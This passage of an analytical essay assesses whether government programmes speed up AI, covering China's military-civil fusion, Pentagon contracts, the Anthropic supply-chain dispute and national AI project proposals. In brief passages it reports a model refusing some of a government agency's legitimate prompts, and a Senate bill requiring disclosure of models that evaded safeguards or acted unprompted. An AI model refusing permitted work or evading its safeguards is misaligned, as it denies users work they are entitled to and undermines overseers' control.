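The gap in computing capacity is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so they could estimate the site's power supply from its cooling units, and then how many Huawei chips it could run. They checked the result against estimates of Huawei's sales.

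They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating at Horinger, equal in performance to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

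China is short of chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's total data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia this year. This exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker.

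More state money would not close the gap quickly. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China by October 2026, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek had spent its whole October round of 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would have got

(105.5 billion ÷ 19 million) × 8 ≈ 44,000 chips.

Each B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the total would be about 111,000 H100 equivalents, or a tenth of Colossus 2. Huawei's own output depends on scarce high-speed memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. By then, however, Nvidia will also get much more computing out of each unit of memory.

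### Does the United States need to copy it?

The case for fusion is strongest on adoption. A newspaper article carried by Magzter argues that both countries' armed forces have tried to use private firms and universities, but that the PLA has done so more systematically. The PLA also sets short deadlines for many projects, which lets it test ideas cheaply. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals and finds that it is pursuing AI for use in every domain of warfare, including for decision support and merging sensor data.

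But requests and contracts don't show that the PLA has working systems. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, notes that by August 2026 the United States had used AI to help plan an air campaign against Iran. At least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the PLA were meanwhile trying to get advanced Nvidia chips. China has had no comparable war in which to use AI, and its military programmes are very secret, so outsiders can't tell which armed forces are ahead. If the PLA is ahead in adoption, the Pentagon could respond by making it easier for small firms to sell to it, much as the US Air Force did with its open competitions. The Pentagon would not need a say in how companies develop their most capable models to do this.

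Fusion may also help with the supply of chips. Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones, which gives Huawei guaranteed customers while its products are still inferior. The Minuteman missile programme gave American chipmakers similar demand in the 1960s. Beijing's policy could eventually give China an independent chip industry, which would make fusion look much more successful in 2035 than it does now. The United States has less reason to copy this policy, because buyers around the world already choose Nvidia's chips.

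The record on frontier models better fits the sceptical view that fusion is a slogan that promised more than it delivered. Private money paid for DeepSeek's breakthrough, state-owned companies still win the most valuable of the military's published AI contracts, and China's developers relied on foreign chips. Chinese leaders have also used the phrase less often in public in recent years, although McFaul and colleagues think the leaders' goals are the same. A reasonable guess is that fusion has brought China's best models forward by less than a year. China is only a few months behind the United States, which may support the argument that the two countries are in a race, but it doesn't show that fusion is the reason the gap is so small.

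Military-civil fusion may even have slowed Chinese AI. American officials have repeatedly cited it as a reason to restrict chip exports, since they cannot be sure that the Chinese military won't use chips sold to a Chinese company. Washington would probably have imposed some controls anyway as Chinese AI improved. But fusion made it harder for Chinese companies to argue that they were purely civilian, and they now pay five times the normal price for a server. American AI companies that entered a similar arrangement with the military could face the same suspicion from foreign customers, who now buy most of their advanced AI from the United States.

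## The Pentagon and the AI companies, 2017 to 2026

American AI companies already work for the military, though under ordinary contracts rather than a national policy of military-civil fusion. The Pentagon bought nearly all the early microchips, but it is a minor customer for AI. Private companies developed AI with far more money than the Pentagon has offered them.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use commercial AI to analyse its drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied software that picked out vehicles, buildings and other objects. When employees learned about the work in 2018, thousands signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that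 ruled out work on weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025.

Press reports put Google's share of the contract at about $9 million. The company's revenue that year was $137 billion, so refusing the work cost it little. Maven carried on with other contractors. Palantir, the company run by Karp, now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Google's departure may have delayed Maven by some months, but it did not slow image recognition itself, which Google and its competitors were improving for civilian customers anyway.

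### What the companies agreed to build

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It wanted help with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Doug Matty, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that using commercial products would speed up the use of AI in combat, intelligence and office work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). He did not claim that the Pentagon would speed up the invention of AI.

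The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. This is clearly a closer relationship than that of seller and buyer, but the companies were mostly adapting models they had already trained for other users.

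AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons. An updated version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

OpenAI denies agreeing to this. It says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract leaves it out. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this wording, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted it.

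The Pentagon had a practical reason to ask. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An officer studying an enemy's chemical weapons could easily have the same problem, although a model that rarely refuses also gives less protection against misuse.

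### How small the contracts are

The four agreements are together worth at most $800 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend $175–185 billion on capital investments that year, mostly on servers and data centres. At that rate, it spends $800 million in less than two days. Alphabet also spent about $60 billion on research and development in 2025. Anthropic is much smaller, but in February 2026 it raised $30 billion from private investors, 150 times the maximum value of its agreement.

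The Pentagon requested a larger sum, $13.4 billion, for AI and autonomous systems as a whole in fiscal year 2026, but more than $9 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft.

| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| The four agreements, if all pay the maximum over two years | $0.4 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Meta, capital investment planned for 2026 | $115–135 billion |
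| Alphabet, capital investment planned for 2026 | $175–185 billion |
| Amazon, capital investment planned for 2026 | about $200 billion |

The company figures are the plans they announced early in the year, and Amazon's includes warehouses as well as data centres.

These sums can be converted into a rough estimate of time. Alphabet's planned investment for 2026 is about double what it spent in 2025. If AI spending doubles every year and a government adds a share s to it, the industry reaches each level of spending sooner by

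time saved = log₂(1 + s) years.

The three companies in the table planned to spend about $505 billion. An extra $0.4 billion adds 0.08% to that and saves about ten hours. If the Pentagon had spent its whole $13.4 billion on training better models instead of buying drones, it would have saved about two weeks. The effect could be larger for a small company, since an extra $100 million saves about five days for a firm that spends $10 billion a year.

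Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the companies spend all the money on better models and that progress depends only on spending. But they also leave out benefits other than cash. A company whose model has passed the military's security tests may find it easier to sell to banks and hospitals, and its engineers may learn something from unusually demanding users. These benefits would have to be worth many times the contracts to make much difference. The Pentagon's money barely affects how fast the companies improve AI, although the companies are speeding up the Pentagon's use of it.

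### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Pentagon's money gave it little influence over the companies, but it had other powers, and in 2026 it used them against Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

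Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these written limits. Once Claude was running on military systems, the company could not see what users asked the model, change it or switch it off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists all three points among the undisputed facts.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the whole department. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put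 an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute was mainly about who should set the limits, not about any planned operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

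Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon.

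On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, signed the four-page memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, under two separate laws. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

The first law dates from 2010 and lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and on 9 March it filed one case in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

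| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because nothing suggests that it would sabotage its model | Yes, because it can restrict what the model does, whatever its motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
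| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had penalised the company without first hearing its side. She found no evidence that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after installation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but not that it could punish Anthropic in this way.

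The D.C. Circuit took a different view. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and they also held that the President and the Secretary of War, rather than judges, must balance the risks of a new technology.

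Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive, and so considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that Congress had written the law against people who deceive the government and subvert its systems. She argued that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a contract limit that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. This account of both readings comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

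The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander should not have to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Michael said in a court statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Elected leaders, unlike a company's executives, are also answerable for how the country fights. Because nobody can fully predict how a model will behave, the Pentagon has to place some trust in the people who trained it.

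Those are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic's best reply is that it had offered to help the Pentagon do that. A company that states its terms openly and helps the customer switch suppliers behaves very differently from one that hides a flaw in its product. If the government can treat the two alike, any contractor that refuses a demand risks a penalty well beyond losing the contract.

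On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's sensitive systems, despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

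### A small customer with large powers

The dispute suggests that the Pentagon could slow a frontier AI company much more easily than it could speed one up. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million.

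Hegseth's first announcement could have done far more damage. Anthropic trains its models on computers supplied by Amazon and Google, both military contractors. If the government had made them stop all business with Anthropic, the company would have lost most of its computing power. The government later retreated, telling the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

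The dispute probably had little effect on Anthropic's research. The company announced Mythos on 7 April, five weeks after the designation, but the model must have been well advanced before the dispute came to a head, so its release doesn't show that the designation was harmless. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos soon afterwards, which shows that parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best work.

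### Has the military adopted AI faster?

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's biggest attempt to spread AI through its workforce. It opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, at first with only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had announced its plan to join in February, so it took more than six months to bring the military a product the public could already use. The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, but the dispute prevented it.

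The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to provide their technology "for lawful operational use", the kind of condition that Anthropic had refused.

Meanwhile the Pentagon had to remove Claude from systems that depended on it. An order of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Maven Smart System had switched months earlier, so Maven has continued after losing both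 Google and Anthropic.

Michael said the change had "been great", that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than either. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he is not a neutral judge, and he offered no test results. His better argument was that relying on one model had been a mistake, because the leading company can change from month to month. The Pentagon required second sources for microchips in the 1960s for a similar reason. But it could have added other suppliers without banning Anthropic, and engineers who spent the summer replacing Claude could not spend that time on new uses for AI.

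Government versions also lag behind commercial ones. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or connect other software to it. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate, and access to these features may have varied, since the Pentagon was already training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Another official was keener on the government tools and had told staff to run every piece of work through AI before bringing it in.

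If the official's estimate is roughly right, the Pentagon's problem is getting existing AI to its staff. Better models would not help much until it solves that problem. Security testing explains part of the delay, and some of that testing is worthwhile, because a faulty model on a classified network could do serious harm.

The agreements and GenAI.mil have probably brought widespread military use of AI forward by about a year. The effect is unlikely to be much larger, because agencies had been using Claude through other contractors since 2024, before the Pentagon signed any of the four agreements. By then the armed services had also started using generative AI for tasks such as technical support and file searches.

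Faster adoption could lead to better AI, as it did with the microchip, if military users taught the companies something other customers could not. But ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, over 250 times the number of people GenAI.mil is meant to serve. Military users may find unusual faults, but secrecy makes it harder for companies to learn from them. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, which protects military secrets but denies the company most of the feedback it would get from an ordinary customer.

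### The Senate's oversight bill

The Pentagon could also use its position as a customer to learn more about how the companies work. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

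Companies would have to report who can access the weights of their trained models, how they protect those weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. Every 90 days they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model once they knew it was serious.

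Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and disloyal employees, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". These aims are compatible because both require the Pentagon to know what is happening inside the companies. The reporting would take some staff time but is unlikely to slow companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI.

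A weakness of the bill is that it relies on companies wanting the Pentagon's business. Google gave up its Maven contract in 2018 at almost no cost, and a company that found the new rules too burdensome could do the same. Most would probably stay, because the reports are a small burden compared with the value of access to a growing market. But a company that left, or one that the Pentagon had banned, could keep building equally powerful models without having to report anything under the bill.

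## Proposals for a national AI project

The Pentagon's contracts are too small to change the pace of AI much, but a national project could be far bigger. Since 2024, people have proposed plans ranging from a new Manhattan Project to public ownership of the AI companies. Few of them give speed as their main reason. Most want better security, public control or a share of the profits.

### From joint venture to confiscation

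People in Silicon Valley had discussed a government AI project for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at any intellectual task. He imagined a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud computing providers, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and didn't necessarily expect the state to own it. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

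Aschenbrenner presented a national AI project mainly as a forecast, but he also argued that it was the only sane option. He thought that private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also feared that competing start-ups would neglect safety, whereas a single project with a clear lead would have time to pause. That last argument is a reason to slow development down. His forecast runs until 2028, but Congress has not funded such a project so far.

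In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Karp at Palantir. The recommendation gave no budget or deadline, but it called for Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the Secretary of Defense to give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others.

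A priority rating would help the project that held it more than it would help AI as a whole. When chips are scarce, a national project would take chips that Google or OpenAI would otherwise have bought. The rating could save more time on turbines and electrical transformers, because AI companies compete for those with buyers from other industries. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, also criticised the Commission for urging a race on "threadbare evidence".

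In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Chessen and Martell propose a programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings instead of a secret military project. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that because AGI will be useful in so many fields, the country that applies it best will gain more than the one that invents it first. They also argue that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as the atomic bomb made people distrust nuclear power, and might start a race to build power stations and data centres, which China excels at building.

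The proposed civilian programme has seven aims: spreading AI through the economy, practical uses such as health care, research that companies neglect, safety and security, better data, more electricity, and diplomacy with China. The research funding is most likely to speed up AI itself. Companies are investing heavily in one family of designs, the transformer, and a government could pay for alternatives, much as DARPA paid for packet switching before there was a market. Unlike Apollo, the programme has neither a single goal nor a deadline, so it more closely resembles an industrial policy.

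In 2026 the debate turned to who should own the AI companies. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the government a 50% stake in the major ones (Ma (2026), in Fortune). According to Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, seven commissioners would run a fund that pays out 5% of its value each year for cash payments to Americans and other benefits. The commissioners would also have to promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition. President Trump, who was also considering government stakes, said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" (quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested giving the government 5% of each leading company (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to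 give the US government*).

The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, objects that both Trump's and Sanders's plans could let the state control AI. The plans might also slow AI development, because investors who expect to lose half of what they own will put less money into new data centres, though losing a 5% stake would hardly matter.

Others want the state to take over the companies completely. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them, and running their computers like a public utility. (Sanders here is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize the AI companies under the Defense Production Act without waiting for a crash, and to pay their owners nothing.

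Karp wants a union of the state and the software industry, but he opposes nationalizing the leading AI companies. In June he warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" them, according to Fortune (2026).

### How much faster could a national project go?

The most careful estimate comes from Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. They neither recommend a national project nor predict one. They suppose that the US government starts it, pools the private sector's AI computers, and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They then work out how large a model it could train, using the relationship

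training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves in practice.

The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Berg and Ho put NASA's peak at 0.8%, or $244 billion, and use that figure for three years of spending. (Chessen and Martell give 0.4% for both programmes.) They assume that 80% of the money buys hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, and they expect this to improve by 30% a year. Three years of purchases would therefore provide

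0.8 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.

This figure takes the place of the number of chips times their speed. Chips work twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers. Berg and Ho assume 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which gives

1.7 × 10²² × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

They also approach the question from the supply side, using projected Nvidia sales to estimate that a project that pooled most American AI computing would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the same formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations. (Their text gives 3 × 10²⁹ here, which doesn't match their method.) Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model at the time.

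Earlier work at Epoch AI had asked whether companies could reach roughly this scale by 2030, so Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could reach it about two years early. The gain depends on how fast private training runs would have grown. If they grew fourfold each year from Grok 3, released in February 2025, they would be 500 times larger after

log 500 ÷ log 4 ≈ 4.5 years,

in August 2029. That is 20 months after the national project. Epoch AI now puts the growth rate at about fivefold a year, in which case companies would get there around the end of 2028 and the project would save only one year.

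Pooling existing computers accounts for much of this. Berg and Ho think it would give the largest developer four or five times as much computing power, which is worth about a year of growth. The gain is slightly smaller using more recent figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together had 6.1 million. Combining them would have given OpenAI 3.5 times as much computing power, or nine to eleven months of growth. The country would gain those months only once, and pooling would not increase its total number of chips.

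### What private companies have built since

Berg and Ho published their estimate in July 2025. Private spending has since overtaken their imaginary project.

| | National project, as Berg and Ho imagined it | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $244 billion | more than $720 billion in 2026 (four companies) |
| Share of US GDP | 0.8% | about 2.4% |
| Computing at the end of 2027 | 27 million H100 equivalents | about 41 million (five developers) |
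| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | about 5 × 10²⁶ (largest known so far) |

The spending figure covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). It includes data centres abroad and some spending unrelated to AI. Even so, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter alone at over $210 billion, nearly as much as a whole year at NASA's peak would cost. The 41 million figure projects the five developers' 6.1 million forward two years, assuming it grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate for computing capacity in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

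If the government now added $244 billion a year to the companies' $720 billion, total spending would rise by about a third. By Fitzgerald's count, the companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that growth rate, the government's money would save about six months (log 1.34 ÷ log 1.84 ≈ 0.48 years). This assumes that the extra money buys extra chips, but in a market this tight, some of it would only raise chip prices.

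A national project would still have the advantage that it could put all its computing power into a single model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If the whole site ran for 100 days using 8-bit numbers, as Berg and Ho assume for their project, it could do about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, a sixth of what the project could do. At recent growth rates, a private company would close that gap in a little over a year.

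But companies don't seem to want a run that large. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have trained a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations by running all its computers for 100 days. That is some 24 times the largest known run, Grok 4. OpenAI used about half of its computing that year to serve customers, and in 2024 most of what it spent on research and development went on experiments instead of final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use these experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to an expensive run. Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, perhaps because xAI lacked some of its competitors' methods. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but extra compute doesn't bring a proportional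 gain in ability.

Experiments also take time, however many chips a project has. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a developer has to test its methods at intermediate scales first, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. A project that tried to scale up 500-fold in two and a half years would have to skip some of those tests or run them at the same time, and a mistake in the final run would waste more money than any company has put into one model.

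Electricity may be a tighter limit than Berg and Ho thought. They estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average, and point out that power companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027. But OpenAI needed 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 29 gigawatts. Even if every chip in the project had the benefit of two further years of 40% annual efficiency gains, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, twice their estimate. They seem to have assumed that a chip working at 40% of its maximum speed uses 40% of its maximum power, but a busy chip uses most of its maximum power. The project could still spread the training over several sites, but it would not fit into one place as easily as they suggest.

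A national project would also have to hire researchers away from the companies it was trying to overtake. Many are foreign citizens, who would struggle to get security clearances. Others would not want to work for the military or for a government salary. The companies would have to combine software, chips and research plans that they developed separately. If this took a year, the delay would cancel out everything the project gained by pooling their computers.

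Pooling would also avoid duplicated work, since rival companies repeat many of one another's experiments. If AI systems come to do most AI research, computers will partly replace researchers, and having 3.5 times as many computers could matter much more than it does now. But a single project would pursue fewer independent lines of research, and DARPA's early preference for symbolic AI shows the risk of one funder favouring the wrong approach. The project might bring better AI forward by several months if it is run well, but could easily delay it if it is run badly.

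### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and still designs nuclear weapons, leads the mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but the mission is mostly about civilian science. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", which would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

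In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects, or about $18 million per project (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). NASA joined the same day to apply AI to its own scientific and engineering problems (NASA, 2026). The department had signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies supply models and chips, and the government provides scientific data, laboratories and problems to solve.

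It isn't clear how much of the Genesis Mission's money is new. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, the official in charge, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. If the money would otherwise have paid for physics or chemistry, the mission counts as an acceleration only if its results are better than what that research would have produced.

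Doubling productivity in ten years means raising it by about 7% a year, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The number of papers is a poor measure because AI makes papers easier to write. Scientists would also have used commercial AI without the Genesis mission, so a rise in output after 2025 would be weak evidence that the mission worked. A fairer test would compare projects that narrowly won Genesis funding with those that narrowly missed it, as Howell and colleagues did for Air Force awards.

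Genesis can show whether federal agencies are able to share their data and computers, which is where Glushkov's network failed in the Soviet Union. It may also show whether a government can speed up the use of AI in fields where companies see little profit. Learning this requires neither a merger of the AI companies nor a military budget. Genesis can't show whether a government would build a frontier model sooner than a company, because it isn't trying to build one.

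### Is the Manhattan Project the right comparison?

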